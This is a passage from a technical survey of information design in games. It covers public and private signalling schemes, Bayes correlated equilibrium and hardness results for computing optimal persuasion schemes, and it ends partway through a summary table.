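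Take x = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and z = 1.5. One firm's payoffs are then as follows, and the game is symmetric.

| | Good state, other invests | Good state, other does not | Bad state, other invests | Bad state, other does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | 2.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Do not invest | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each firm does better by investing in the good state and by not investing in the bad state, whatever the other firm does. In the bad state, however, each firm would get 0.6 if both invested and 0 if neither did.

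If the principal reveals nothing, a firm expects (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25 from investing alone, or −0.15 with the bonus if the other firm invests too. Neither therefore invests, and welfare is 0. If the principal reveals the state, both firms invest in the good state and neither does in the bad one, so expected welfare is ½ × (2.1 + 2.1) = 2.1.

To do better, the principal has to solve the programme over all four profiles. The two in which only one firm invests cannot be recommended. Let c and d be the probabilities of announcing "only the first firm invests" in the good and the bad state. The first firm complies if 0.5c ≥ d. The second firm, which would collect the bonus by investing too, stays out only if 0.6c ≤ 0.9d. The first condition requires c ≥ 2d and the second requires c ≤ 1.5d, so both probabilities must be zero.

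That leaves "both invest" and "neither invests". Let g and b be the probabilities of announcing "both invest" in the good and the bad state. Each firm complies if

0.6g − 0.9b ≥ 0,

since investing alongside the other firm gains it 0.6 in the good state and costs it 0.9 in the bad one. Welfare is 2.1g + 0.6b. The principal should therefore set g = 1 and make b as large as the constraint allows, which is 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. Welfare is then 2.1 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 2.5. The remaining constraint, that a firm stays out when it hears "neither invests", holds because the firms then know that the state is bad.

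For general x and ε, the same steps give (x + ε)/(1 − ε) as the probability of investment in the bad state, as long as this is below 1. A positive ε raises this probability because it increases the gain from investing in the good state and reduces the loss in the bad one.

After the recommendation "both invest", the good state has a posterior probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6, and each firm is indifferent between investing and not investing. All of its expected gain comes from the other firm's investment. If the principal could order both firms to invest in every state, welfare would be 2.7, so information alone achieves most of that.

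### When the agents should know everything

Partial disclosure does better than full disclosure here only because z is large. Getting both firms to invest in the bad state adds 2(z − 0.9) to welfare, which is negative if z is below 0.9. For smaller spillovers, full disclosure already leads to the best outcome in each state, so no public or private scheme can improve on it.

Full disclosure is always optimal when there is a single agent whose payoffs the principal shares. Bergemann and Morris point out that this need not hold when a benevolent principal faces several agents, because the agents may not act in their joint interest. It does hold if all the agents have identical payoffs and play the equilibrium that the principal prefers. Suppose that every agent gets u(a, θ), and let a*(θ) be the action profile that maximises u in state θ. If the agents know θ, then a*(θ) is a Nash equilibrium,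 because no deviation can raise the common payoff above its maximum. Full disclosure therefore gives the agents the highest possible payoff in each state, so no signalling scheme can do better on average.

The argument needs both conditions. In the investment game, a firm's payoff does not include the benefit of its investment to the other firm, so in the bad state the best profile for the two together is not an equilibrium. Even with identical payoffs, the agents may settle on something worse than a*(θ). Suppose two colleagues each get 3 if both switch to a new system, 2 if both keep the old one and 0 if they differ. Both may keep the old system even though they know the new one is better, because neither gains by switching alone.

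### Choosing among equilibria

The programme guarantees that complying is an equilibrium, but the agents may play a different one. In the investment game, after the announcement "both invest", a firm that expects the other not to invest would get 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1 by investing, so neither firm investing is also an equilibrium. The figure of 2.5 therefore depends on the favoured-equilibrium assumption. With a single agent, that assumption would only settle ties.

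The assumption is more plausible when the agents would themselves choose the equilibrium that the principal favours. In the investment game they would, because each firm expects 1.5 if both invest after the announcement and nothing if neither does. Two firms that could talk beforehand would therefore agree to comply.

*Strategic Ignorance and Information Design* (Taneva and Wiseman, 2025) gives an example in which speculators decide whether to attack a currency that is equally likely to be weak or strong, and a principal wants to prevent a successful attack. In a version with two speculators, a lone attacker earns 2 if the currency is weak and loses 1 if it is strong. If both attack, each earns 1.5 if the currency is weak and 1 if it is strong. A speculator who stays out earns 0.

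Under the best scheme here, the principal publicly recommends "do not attack" whenever the currency is strong and half the time when it is weak, and recommends "attack" otherwise. After "do not attack", the currency is strong with probability 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, so a lone attacker expects 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0 and is indifferent between attacking and staying out. The principal prevents a successful attack with probability 3/4. At the same posterior, however, the speculators could both attack and earn 1.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about 1.17 each. The favoured-equilibrium assumption therefore requires them to settle on an outcome that is worse for both. The assumption seems much safer when the principal wants what is good for the agents than when their interests conflict.

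Other selection rules produce smaller gains. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* studies public signals when the principal can induce an equilibrium only if the agents believe it is risk dominant. In a symmetric game with two agents and two actions, an action is risk dominant if an agent would choose it when they thought the other agent was equally likely to take either action. In the investment game, this rule raises the posterior needed for investment from 0.6 to about 0.63 and lowers the best welfare from 2.5 to about 2.45. Worst-case selection, which assumes the firms will stay out whenever that is an equilibrium, is stricter still.

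Taneva and Wiseman keep the favoured-equilibrium assumption but question whether the agents will listen. They let each agent publicly refuse to look at the signal before anyone acts. In the currency example, a speculator who has refused will attack, because under the prior attacking has the higher expected payoff whatever the other does. The other speculator knows this and attacks too, since joining an attack is profitable in either state. A speculator who refuses therefore earns 1.25 on average, compared with 0.375 under the principal's scheme, and the principal can no longer prevent any attack. Refusing helps only if the others can see it and the agent cannot take it back. An agent who secretly ignored the signal would gain nothing, because the others would not change their behaviour.

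### Why randomising agents break the programme

The public programme assumes that after each signal the agents play a definite profile, but some games have no equilibrium of that kind. In matching pennies, one agent wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they don't. One agent wants to depart from any profile the principal announces, so no choice of probabilities satisfies the constraints. The game still has an equilibrium, in which both agents choose at random.

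In other games the programme has a solution, but a better equilibrium exists. In chicken, the solution is to announce who swerves, which gives a total payoff of 9, while the mixed equilibrium gives 9.33. The principal cannot reproduce the mixed equilibrium by drawing the two actions at random and announcing them, because that equilibrium depends on each driver being unsure what the other will do.

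If the principal can recommend randomised actions, the programme is no longer finite or linear. First, there are infinitely many possible recommendations, since each agent can randomise with any probability. Merging recommendations no longer reduces them to a finite list, because averaging two randomised equilibria generally makes the agents' actions depend on each other, which independent randomising cannot do. Second, the probability of an action profile is now the product of the agents' separate probabilities. If the principal chooses those as well, the programme multiplies unknowns together and is not linear. The concave envelope still gives the correct answer, but computing it requires finding the best equilibrium, randomised or not, at every posterior.

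Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, study agents whose payoffs do not depend on one another's actions. After a public signal, each agent faces a separate decision in which at least one pure action is optimal. If each agent chooses whether to act and the principal always prefers more agents to act, half of the persuasion constraints are unnecessary. Whenever an agent told not to act would rather act, the principal can recommend acting instead and lose nothing.

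Under the same assumption, *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) shows that persuading a group in public is equivalent to persuading a single agent who chooses the entire profile and whose payoff is the sum of everyone's payoffs. A profile is best for this single agent exactly when each action in it is best for the agent who takes it. The equivalence fails when there are externalities. In the dilemma with an uncertain reward, the single agent would cooperate whenever θ was above −3, while the real agents cooperate only if θ averages at least 1.

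When agents do randomise after a public signal, the principal can usually gain from private recommendations. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) proves this for games with three or more randomising agents, using linear programming. The correlated equilibria of a game form a many-sided solid whose faces are the persuasion constraints, and an objective that is linear in the probabilities is almost always highest at a single corner. With n agents and two actions each, there are 2n persuasion constraints, and at most 2n + 1 action profiles can have positive probability at a corner. If all n agents randomise, all 2ⁿ profiles have positive probability. Three randomising agents therefore produce eight profiles, but a corner allows at most seven, so the equilibrium is not a corner and some correlated equilibrium almost always does better.

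Rudov and colleagues show that in games with more actions, apart from exceptional games, a Nash equilibrium is a corner exactly when at most two agents randomise. So with two agents, the randomised equilibrium may be best for some objective, though in chicken that objective is not the sum of the payoffs.

### Private recommendations and Bayes correlated equilibrium

With private recommendations, the principal still draws a whole profile with probability φ(θ, a), but tells each agent only their own part of it. The objective and the probability conditions stay the same. The persuasion constraint becomes

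Σ_θ Σ_{a₋ᵢ} μ(θ) φ(θ, a) [uᵢ(a, θ) − uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0

for every agent i, every recommended action aᵢ and every other action b. The new sum runs over everything the others might have heard, because agent i does not know which of these it was.

Each private constraint is the sum of several public ones, so a scheme that satisfies the public constraints also satisfies the private ones. The reverse is false, since a sum can be positive when some of its terms are negative. Under the favoured-equilibrium assumption, private signals therefore never do worse than public ones, and they do better when the principal can use slack in one situation to cover a shortfall in another. With thirty agents and two actions each, the private programme also has only 60 persuasion constraints, compared with about 32 billion in the public one, although both have the same enormous number of unknowns. Dughmi and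 Xu compare the two programmes for agents without externalities and show that the best private scheme can beat the best public one by a factor that grows polynomially.

Bergemann and Morris call a rule that satisfies the private constraints a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Aumann's correlated equilibrium is the special case with one state, and the prosecutor's problem is the special case with one agent. A principal can produce a joint pattern of states and actions through some form of communication exactly when the pattern is a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

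Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, split the problem into two steps. The first describes all the Bayes correlated equilibria, and the second picks the one the principal likes best. The first step does not involve the principal's goals, so its answer is useful even where nobody is designing the information. In the investment game, for example, no firm invests in the bad state with probability above 2/3 in any Bayes correlated equilibrium. An economist who knows the payoffs and the prior, but not what information the firms have, can therefore predict that each firm will stay out at least a third of the time when the state is bad, assuming the firms share the prior and play some equilibrium.

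Agents often have information of their own. The principal's rule can then depend on what each agent already knows, with a separate persuasion constraint for each thing an agent might know. The 2016 article gives the example of a depositor at a bank that is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A depositor who leaves the money in the bank gains 0.9 if the bank is solvent and loses 1 if it is not, while withdrawing yields 0. A regulator wants to make withdrawals as rare as possible. If the depositor has no private information, the regulator can prevent withdrawals entirely when the bank is solvent and limit them to one time in ten when it is insolvent.

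Now suppose that the depositor also receives a tip that is correct with probability q, and that the regulator can see the tip. Once q is above about 0.53, the smallest achievable probability of withdrawal from an insolvent bank is 1.9q − 0.9, which is 0.43 when q is 0.7 and 1 when the tip is always right. A less accurate tip makes no difference to the regulator, because on its own it would never persuade the depositor to stay. If the regulator cannot see the tip and must ask about it, the depositor must also be willing to answer honestly, which shrinks the set of achievable outcomes further.

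Bergemann and Morris prove that the pattern also holds with many agents. Giving the agents more information of their own, in a sense they define precisely, shrinks the set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every game.

### Public against private signals

The investment game shows when a principal gains by speaking privately. Let p_G and p_B be the probability that a given firm invests in the good and the bad state, and let r_G and r_B be the probability that both firms do. With private recommendations, a firm that hears "invest" complies if

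x p_G − p_B + ε(r_G + r_B) ≥ 0.

The principal can choose p_B and r_B separately. For a given p_B, r_B equals p_B if the firms always invest together, and it can be as low as 0 if they invest at different times and p_B is at most ½.

If ε is positive, a larger r_B relaxes the constraint, so the firms should always invest together. A public announcement achieves this, so the best private scheme is no better than the best public one. If ε is negative, the firms' investments are substitutes, so each is worth less when the other firm also invests. The principal then wants r_B to be as small as possible, which a public announcement cannot achieve.

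With x = 0.5 and ε = −0.1, the best private scheme tells both firms to invest in the good state. In the bad state, there is a 0.4 probability that it tells only the first firm to invest, a 0.4 probability that it tells only the second, and a 0.2 probability that it tells neither. A firm told to invest does not know whether the state is good and the other firm is also investing, or the state is bad and it is investing alone. Under the best public scheme, both firms invest in the bad state with probability 4/11 (about 0.36), compared with 0.4 for each firm under the private scheme. The table gives expected welfare with z = 1.5. In the row for independent recommendations, both firms always invest in the good state, and the principal makes a separate random draw for each firm in the bad state.

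| Policy | Complements (ε = 0.1) | Substitutes (ε = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Best public scheme | 2.5 | 2.05 |
| Independent private recommendations | 2.46 | 2.08 |
| Best private scheme | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Having only a public channel loses little in this example, because most of the gain from signalling comes from pooling part of the bad state with the good one, which a public announcement can also do.

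Bergemann and Morris distinguish this motive for coordinating the firms, which comes only from the persuasion constraints, from cases where the principal cares directly about whether agents act together. Suppose that there is no bonus, that x = 0.55, and that the principal wants at least one firm to invest. A public signal gets both firms to invest whenever the state is good and 55% of the time when it is bad, or 77.5% of the time overall. With private signals, the principal can always get at least one firm to invest by recommending investment to both firms in the good state and to one of them, chosen by a coin toss, in the bad state. A firm that hears "invest" then believes the state is good with probability 2/3 and expects a small gain from complying.

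The rule that complements favour public signals also depends on the firms being alike. Suppose that there is no bonus and that investing in the good state pays one firm 0.5 and the other 0.9. Private signals can get them to invest in the bad state with probabilities 0.5 and 0.9, so on average 1.7 firms invest. The best public scheme averages 1.5, because any public signal that gets both firms to invest must persuade the more reluctant one. A small enough positive bonus would not close this gap. Zabarnyi's example with three agents works for the same reason, since they need different degrees of confidence before they adopt an offer.

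Taneva (2019), also titled *Information Design*, fully characterises the best scheme for a class of symmetric games with two agents, two actions and two states. The optimum may be a public signal or correlated private signals, but private signals that are independent given the state are never strictly better than every alternative. The investment game shows why this is plausible. If recommendations in the bad state are independent, r_B equals the square of p_B, which lies between the two extremes. Because r_B is multiplied by ε in both welfare and the persuasion constraint, moving it towards one of the extremes improves both. Both columns of the table bear this out, although with substitutes even independent private signals do better than a public one.

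The result does not extend to large markets. Bergemann and Morris studied many firms that choose how much to produce without knowing the level of demand, with a principal who wants to maximise their joint profits. Each firm wants its output to follow demand but also to differ from what the others produce. For some parameter values, the best scheme gives the firms noisy signals of demand that are independent conditional on demand, so total output follows demand while individual firms' outputs vary.

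## Why the programme can be hard to solve: results of 2014–2017

The public programme for the investment game has eight unknowns, and computers routinely solve programmes many thousands of times larger. But three features of a game can make the best scheme infeasible to compute.

One is the number of action profiles, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The number of states affects the difficulty even with two agents, because a scheme splits the prior into posteriors, and the number of possible posteriors grows quickly with the number of states. If every probability must be a multiple of one tenth, there are 66 possible posteriors over three states and about 63 billion over fifty.

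Finding equilibria can also be hard. If there is only one state, finding the best public scheme means finding the best Nash equilibrium, and no polynomial-time algorithm for this is known. Dughmi writes that signalling "inherits" this difficulty.

### A price for each persuasion constraint

Every linear programme has a dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original and one constraint for each of its unknowns. The dual's unknowns act as multipliers on the original constraints. In the three-state dilemma, the principal maximises −8 + (2x₁ + 6x₂ + 10x₃)/3 subject to −3x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 0. Giving this constraint a multiplier of 1 means adding −3x₁ − x₂ + x₃ to the objective, which becomes −8 + (−7x₁ + 3x₂ + 13x₃)/3. The addition cannot lower the total for any scheme that satisfies the constraint. Since each x lies between 0 and 1, the new total is at most −8 + 16/3 = −8/3, so no scheme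 can beat the High and Low rule, which reaches −8/3. Solving the dual finds the multipliers that give the lowest such upper bound, which always equals the optimum.

The dual is useful when a programme has many unknowns but few constraints, because the dual then has few unknowns. The dual may have billions of constraints, but the ellipsoid method can solve it without listing them. At each step, the method needs only a subroutine that takes proposed values for the unknowns and either returns a constraint they violate or confirms that they violate none.

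Dughmi and Xu apply this to private recommendations when each agent either acts or does not, agents' payoffs do not depend on one another's actions, and the principal prefers more of them to act. Let uᵢ(θ) be agent i's gain from acting in state θ, and w(S, θ) the principal's payoff when the set S of agents acts. There is one persuasion constraint per agent, with price αᵢ ≥ 0. The dual is to

minimise Σ_θ y_θ

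subject to y_θ ≥ μ(θ) [w(S, θ) + Σ_{i in S} αᵢ uᵢ(θ)] for every state θ and every set S.

With thirty agents and three states, this programme has 33 unknowns and about 3.2 billion constraints. To check them, the subroutine finds the set S that maximises the bracket in each state. If the principal cares only about how many agents act, the subroutine can pick the agents with the highest αᵢuᵢ(θ) for each group size and compare the results. Dughmi and Xu also prove the converse, that an algorithm for finding the best private scheme would yield one for maximising the bracket, so each problem has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when the other does.

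The method fails for public recommendations because the public programme has separate persuasion constraints for every set S, and each constraint adds a variable to the dual. The dual then has too many variables as well as too many constraints, so even the ellipsoid method's first candidate solution is too large to write down.

### A price for each state

A different dual avoids listing the profiles. Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games*, treat the posteriors themselves as the things to choose. Write p for a posterior, v(p) for the principal's payoff at the equilibrium that follows it, and τ(p) for the probability that the scheme produces it. The principal's problem is to

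maximise Σ_p τ(p) v(p)

subject to Σ_p τ(p) p(θ) = μ(θ) for every state θ, with every τ(p) ≥ 0.

This has infinitely many unknowns but only one constraint per state. Its dual therefore has one price q(θ) per state:

minimise Σ_θ μ(θ) q(θ)

subject to Σ_θ p(θ) q(θ) ≥ v(p) for every posterior p.

The prices define a flat surface that must lie on or above the graph of v. The dual makes this surface as low as possible at the prior, where its height equals that of the concave envelope. In the three-state dilemma, the best prices for θ = −2, 0 and 2 are −8, −8/3 and 8/3. The average price is (−8/3 + 8/3)/2 = 0 under the posterior after High and −8 under the posterior after Low, which are the welfare levels that follow those signals. Under every other posterior, the average price is at least the resulting welfare. Under the prior, it is −8/3, which is again the optimum.

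Because there are so few constraints, an optimal scheme needs at most M + 1 signals when there are M states, as Dughmi points out. The solution can therefore be short even in a game with billions of action profiles.

The hard part is now the subproblem that the ellipsoid method must solve at each step. Given prices for the states, it must find the posterior that maximises equilibrium value minus price,

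v(p) − Σ_θ p(θ) q(θ).

If the answer is zero or less, the prices satisfy every constraint. Otherwise, they violate the constraint for the posterior found. Whether a fast algorithm for the best public scheme exists depends largely on how easy this search is.

### A game where only signalling is hard

In 2014, Dughmi studied two-agent zero-sum games, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, to separate signalling from equilibrium computation. A linear programme finds an equilibrium of such a game in polynomial time, and each agent gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so equilibrium selection does not matter.

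Social welfare is always zero in these games, so Dughmi's principal maximises the payoff of one agent. Adding a third agent who makes no choices and receives the same payoff as the favoured agent extends his result to social welfare. The payoffs of the original two agents cancel, so social welfare equals the third agent's payoff, and maximising it is the same problem.

Private signals would make the principal's task simple. Dughmi cites a result by Peski that the principal should tell the favoured agent as much as possible and the opponent as little as possible. A public signal gives both agents the same information, so the principal has to find information that helps the favoured agent more than the opponent.

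Dughmi's game takes place on a graph, a set of points called vertices, some pairs of which share an edge. The state θ is a vertex, with all vertices equally likely. An attacker picks a vertex a, and a defender picks up to d vertices to protect. The attacker gains 1 if θ and a share an edge, and loses ρ for each of θ and a that the defender has protected. One can think of the graph as a communication network and θ as a weak point, where the attacker can cut a link from θ by striking the vertex at the link's other end.

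Suppose the principal wants to help the attacker. If it reveals θ, the defender protects θ and the attacker gets at most 1 − ρ, which is very low when ρ is large. If it reveals nothing and the graph has about half of all possible edges, the attacker hits an edge about half the time and gets about 0.5. Ideally, the principal names a large clique (a set of vertices in which every two share an edge) that contains θ. An attacker who picks at random within the clique almost always hits an edge, while the defender can protect only a small part of it. The principal's task is therefore to divide the graph into large cliques.

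### Hiding cliques in a random graph

Dughmi's proof uses graphs with hidden cliques. Each graph starts with n vertices, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides whether they share an edge. The largest clique that arises by chance has at most about 2 log₂ n members, or 40 if n is a million. Then k vertices are chosen at random and every missing edge between them is added. The planted clique problem is to find these k vertices from the finished graph.

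If k is at least about 2 log₂ n, a search through small groups of vertices finds the planted clique in roughly n^(log n) steps. Known polynomial-time methods need k to be of order √n, which is about 1,000 for a million vertices. The planted clique conjecture is that, for some k between these sizes, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with even a fixed positive probability.

A good signalling scheme needs cliques that cover most of the graph. Dughmi proves that planting many cliques does not make each one easier to find. Anyone can plant further cliques at random in a graph that already has one. The order of planting does not affect the distribution of the final graph, so no algorithm can distinguish the original clique from the added ones. An algorithm that recovers a fixed fraction of all the cliques would therefore recover the original one with a fixed probability.

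Detecting that a graph contains planted cliques becomes easier when there are many. The added edges eventually exceed the random variation in a coin-toss graph's edge count, so counting edges is enough to detect the cliques' presence. Dughmi's proof therefore relies on the difficulty of finding the cliques.

### Why a good scheme reveals the cliques

The first half of the proof shows that a good scheme exists. Dughmi plants 3n/k cliques of size k, which leave about 5% of the vertices uncovered, and sets ρ times d equal to k/150. The principal announces which planted clique contains θ. With high probability over the choice of graph, this gives the attacker at least 0.8 on average.

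The second half shows that any scheme that gives the attacker clearly more than 0.5, say 0.5 + ε, can be used to find planted cliques:

1. For each signal, compute the posterior and the attacker's equilibrium strategy, which takes polynomial time.
2. Discard any vertex to which either of them gives a probability above 2/(ρd). The defender can protect such vertices well enough to cancel whatever the attacker gains from them. The remaining probability is spread over a number of vertices of order k.
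3. In a coin-toss graph, any two sets of this size share about half of the possible edges. The background edges can therefore give the attacker at most 0.5 + ε/2, and the rest must come from planted edges.
4. It follows that, for a fixed fraction of the planted cliques, some signal leads to a set of vertices that overlaps the clique substantially.
5. From a substantial overlap, an algorithm can recover the whole clique. It draws small samples from the set until one lies entirely inside the clique, then takes the vertices that share an edge with every member of the sample. A further check removes the few strays.

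A polynomial-time algorithm for computing the best scheme would therefore find planted cliques. If the planted clique conjecture is true, no such algorithm exists, even though computing the equilibrium after any given signal is easy.

The theorem leaves open whether an algorithm could come close to the best scheme. If the defender can protect only one vertex, the penalty ρ must grow with k for protection to matter, which widens the range of payoffs. As k grows, a difference of 0.3 in the attacker's payoff becomes a tiny fraction of that range.

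With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) comes within ε of the optimum in polynomial time for each fixed ε, though the time may grow very quickly as ε shrinks. A fully polynomial scheme (FPTAS) also takes time polynomial in 1/ε. Dughmi's first theorem rules out an FPTAS but not a PTAS. He ruled out a PTAS only for a game in which the defender protects up to k/150 vertices at once, and so has far too many actions to list in a table.

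### Sampling the posterior

When there are few agents, an algorithm can find the best scheme within a fixed error in much less than exponential time. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so the exponent grows like the logarithm of the size of the game. For n = 1,024 actions per agent, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰⁸.

Cheng, Cheung and colleagues (2015), in *Mixture Selection, Mechanism Design, and Signaling*, obtain such an algorithm by sampling. They draw s states at random from any posterior p that a scheme produces, and the frequencies in the sample form a new posterior. The average of all the possible new posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, is p, so the principal can replace the original signal with more detailed ones that lead to the sampled posteriors.

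Splitting a signal can make agents stop complying, as it did when the principal split High in the three-state dilemma. Here it does little damage because the payoff table barely changes. Each entry is an average over states, and a sample of s states misses it by more than δ with probability at most 2e^(−sδ²/2). For two agents with n actions each, the table has about n² entries per agent, so s only has to grow in proportion to log n to estimate them all within δ with high probability.

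Agents may also randomise in infinitely many ways, but Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every equilibrium has a close substitute in which each agent picks at random from a list of actions, possibly with repeats, whose length is proportional to log n divided by ε². The algorithm can therefore try every sampled posterior with every pair of such lists. It then solves a linear programme with one unknown per sampled posterior, under the constraint that these posteriors average to the prior.

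The guarantee is a bi-criteria approximation, which relaxes two requirements. The principal's payoff is within ε of the best that any scheme can achieve with exact equilibria, and the agents play an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating. In zero-sum games the second relaxation is harmless, because every approximate equilibrium gives nearly the same payoffs as an exact one.

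*Signaling in Quasipolynomial Time* (Cheng, Cheung and colleagues, 2014) gives an earlier algorithm that is closer to the recommendation programme. It recommends only randomised profiles built from the short lists, which avoids the infinitely many profiles that make the public programme unworkable. For a fixed randomised profile, the persuasion constraints are linear in the posterior, so the principal can merge signals that lead to the same profile. The unknowns are the joint probabilities of each state and each listed profile, and the programme is linear again.

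The running time of this algorithm is polynomial in the number of states and quasi-polynomial only in the number of actions. A large number of states is therefore not an obstacle to near-optimal signalling when there are few agents with few actions each, but it becomes one when there are also many actions or many agents.

Neither algorithm is practical in this form. The bound above requires 1,060 samples to keep one payoff within 0.1 of its true value with 99% probability. With 100 states, 1,060 samples can produce about 10¹⁴⁵ different posteriors.

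### How close a fast algorithm can come

These results left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could come within any fixed error of the optimum in zero-sum games. Bhaskar and colleagues ruled this out under the planted clique conjecture. They also proved a hardness result that assumes only P ≠ NP.

Their NP-hardness proof uses the dual with one variable per state. Let V(μ) be the value of the best scheme when the prior is μ, which is the height of the concave envelope of v at μ. V and v have the same maximum value. Since V is concave, any local maximum is also global. If an algorithm could find nearly optimal schemes for every prior, the ellipsoid method could therefore use its output to find a prior at which V is nearly maximal. The scheme for that prior would include a posterior p at which v(p) is nearly maximal, so an algorithm for signalling could also be used to find a nearly optimal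 single posterior.

Finding the best posterior for the principal is NP-hard in Dughmi's graph game, even if the defender protects only one vertex. Bhaskar and colleagues use a graph with two sides and edges only between them. Deciding whether such a graph contains r vertices on each side with every possible edge between the two groups was already known to be NP-hard. If it does, the principal can make θ equally likely to be any vertex in one group, and the attacker can choose at random from the other. The attacker then always hits an edge, the defender protects θ or the attacker's vertex with probability only 1/r, and the payoff is 1 − ρ/r. Otherwise, no posterior gives quite as much.

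The gap between the two cases is about 1/n⁸, so the theorem applies only to very precise algorithms. It rules out an FPTAS but not a PTAS. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the step from schemes to posteriors loses less accuracy than their proof allows for. If they are right, the conclusion would be stronger.

The proof that rules out a PTAS replaces the defender with an opponent who sets traps. The favoured agent picks a vertex and gets 1 if it shares an edge with θ and 0 otherwise, unless the opponent replaces this payoff with one of a large number of traps. Each trap assigns every vertex a payoff to the favoured agent, which is −18 with probability 0.0375 and 2 otherwise, or 1.25 on average. In one kind of trap the agent gets the payoff assigned to the vertex it picked, and in the other it gets the payoff assigned to θ.

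If the agent's choice and the posterior are both spread over enough vertices, every trap gives the agent a payoff of more than 1, so the opponent avoids them all. If either is concentrated on too few vertices, some trap gives the agent −18 on all of those vertices. The principal must therefore spread each posterior over many vertices, as in Dughmi's game, but the payoffs now stay between −18 and 2 however large the graph is.

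With high probability, this game has a scheme worth at least 0.99, and any scheme worth at least 0.97 reveals planted cliques. If planted cliques cannot be found in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error of 0.02, or 0.001 once the payoffs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The proof does not rule out fast algorithms with a larger error, such as 0.05.

Rubinstein (2019) reached a similar conclusion from a different assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, which had been in circulation since 2015. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three of them, takes a number of steps that grows exponentially in n. Rubinstein proved that, if this is true, coming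 within some fixed error of the best scheme takes about N to the power log N steps in a game with N actions per agent, which almost exactly matches the running time of the quasi-polynomial algorithm.

His proof turns 3SAT into a puzzle whose conditions each involve two variables, then turns the puzzle into a game. He divides the n variables into about √n blocks of about √n variables each. Each agent names a block and a value for every variable in it, and the payoffs depend on whether the agents' answers are consistent with the conditions. There are about n pairs of blocks and about n conditions, so two randomly chosen blocks share a condition with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Because each action specifies values for a whole block, the number of actions, N, is exponential in √n. If N = 2^√n, then N^(log₂ N) = 2^n, so an algorithm that solved the game much faster than N^(log₂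 N) would solve the puzzle faster than the hypothesis allows.

Rubinstein designs the state so that the signal has to carry a complete solution to the puzzle. The state includes proposed values for one random block, and both agents gain by being consistent with them. The favoured agent also gets a small bonus for being consistent with the other agent. The best scheme announces a full solution without revealing which block the state contains. If the puzzle has no solution, the agents' answers conflict often enough to reduce the favoured agent's payoff by a fixed amount.

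A PTAS is unlikely to be NP-hard in zero-sum games, because the quasi-polynomial algorithm would then solve every NP problem in quasi-polynomial time and refute the exponential time hypothesis. Both papers therefore needed assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that a PTAS becomes NP-hard if the principal cares about which actions the agents choose and not only about their payoffs. The quasi-polynomial algorithm is consistent with this result because it handles such goals only by letting the agents play approximate equilibria. The same article contains a separate hardness result for road networks.

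Rubinstein also studied a principal who announces one scheme and secretly uses another, while the agents believe the announcement. Finding the best pair of schemes is even harder. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to guarantee an error even slightly below 1. He acknowledges that the model depends on the agents never discovering the deception.

### Public persuasion without externalities

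Zero-sum games involve two agents with opposed interests. Dughmi and Xu studied agents who do not interact strategically and found that the best public scheme is still hard to compute when there are many agents.

In this game, each vertex of an n-vertex graph is both an agent and a state, and all states are equally likely. Agent i gains 1/2 from acting if the state is i, loses 1 if the state shares an edge with i, and loses 1/(4n) in any other state. Not acting yields 0. The principal's payoff is the fraction of agents who act.

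After any public signal, the agents who act form an independent set, meaning a set of vertices with no edges between them. Suppose i and j share an edge and the posterior gives state i at least as much probability as state j. If state i has positive probability, agent j's expected payoff from acting is at most p(j)/2 − p(i), which is negative, so j does not act. If both states have probability zero, neither agent can gain from acting.

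On a ring of five vertices, for example, an independent set has at most two members, so a public signal can persuade at most two agents in five. The principal reaches this limit by announcing a pair of non-adjacent vertices that contains the state, choosing between the two such pairs with equal probability. Revealing the state persuades only one agent in five, and revealing nothing persuades none.

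Private recommendations do much better. The principal can tell each agent to act whenever the state is not one of that agent's two neighbours. The agent then gains 1/2 in one state and loses 1/20 in each of two others, so the principal can also tell the agent to act with probability 0.4 in one neighbouring state. Each agent acts with probability 3.4/5 = 0.68, compared with 0.4 under the best public scheme. The principal can compute this private scheme easily by treating each agent separately.

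For larger graphs, finding a good public scheme amounts to covering most of the vertices with a few large independent sets, which is a form of graph colouring. Khot and Saket proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which q such sets of nearly equal size cover almost every vertex from graphs in which every independent set contains less than 1/q² of the vertices. In the first kind of graph, the principal can persuade nearly 1/q of the agents by announcing which of the q sets contains the state. In the second kind, every public signal persuades less than 1/q² of them. For q = 3, the principal can therefore persuade about 1/3 of the agents in the first case and less than 1/9 in the second.

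Because q can be arbitrarily large, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation to the best public scheme unless P = NP. The proof depends on exact obedience, because an agent who would accept a small expected loss might act alongside a neighbour. For such agents, Cheng and colleagues gave an algorithm in 2015 that runs in polynomial time for any fixed margins of error.

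### Which assumption supports which result

These theorems all have the form "no fast algorithm exists, unless", but the condition after "unless" differs. The table lists what each one excludes.

| Source | Game | What no polynomial-time algorithm can do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
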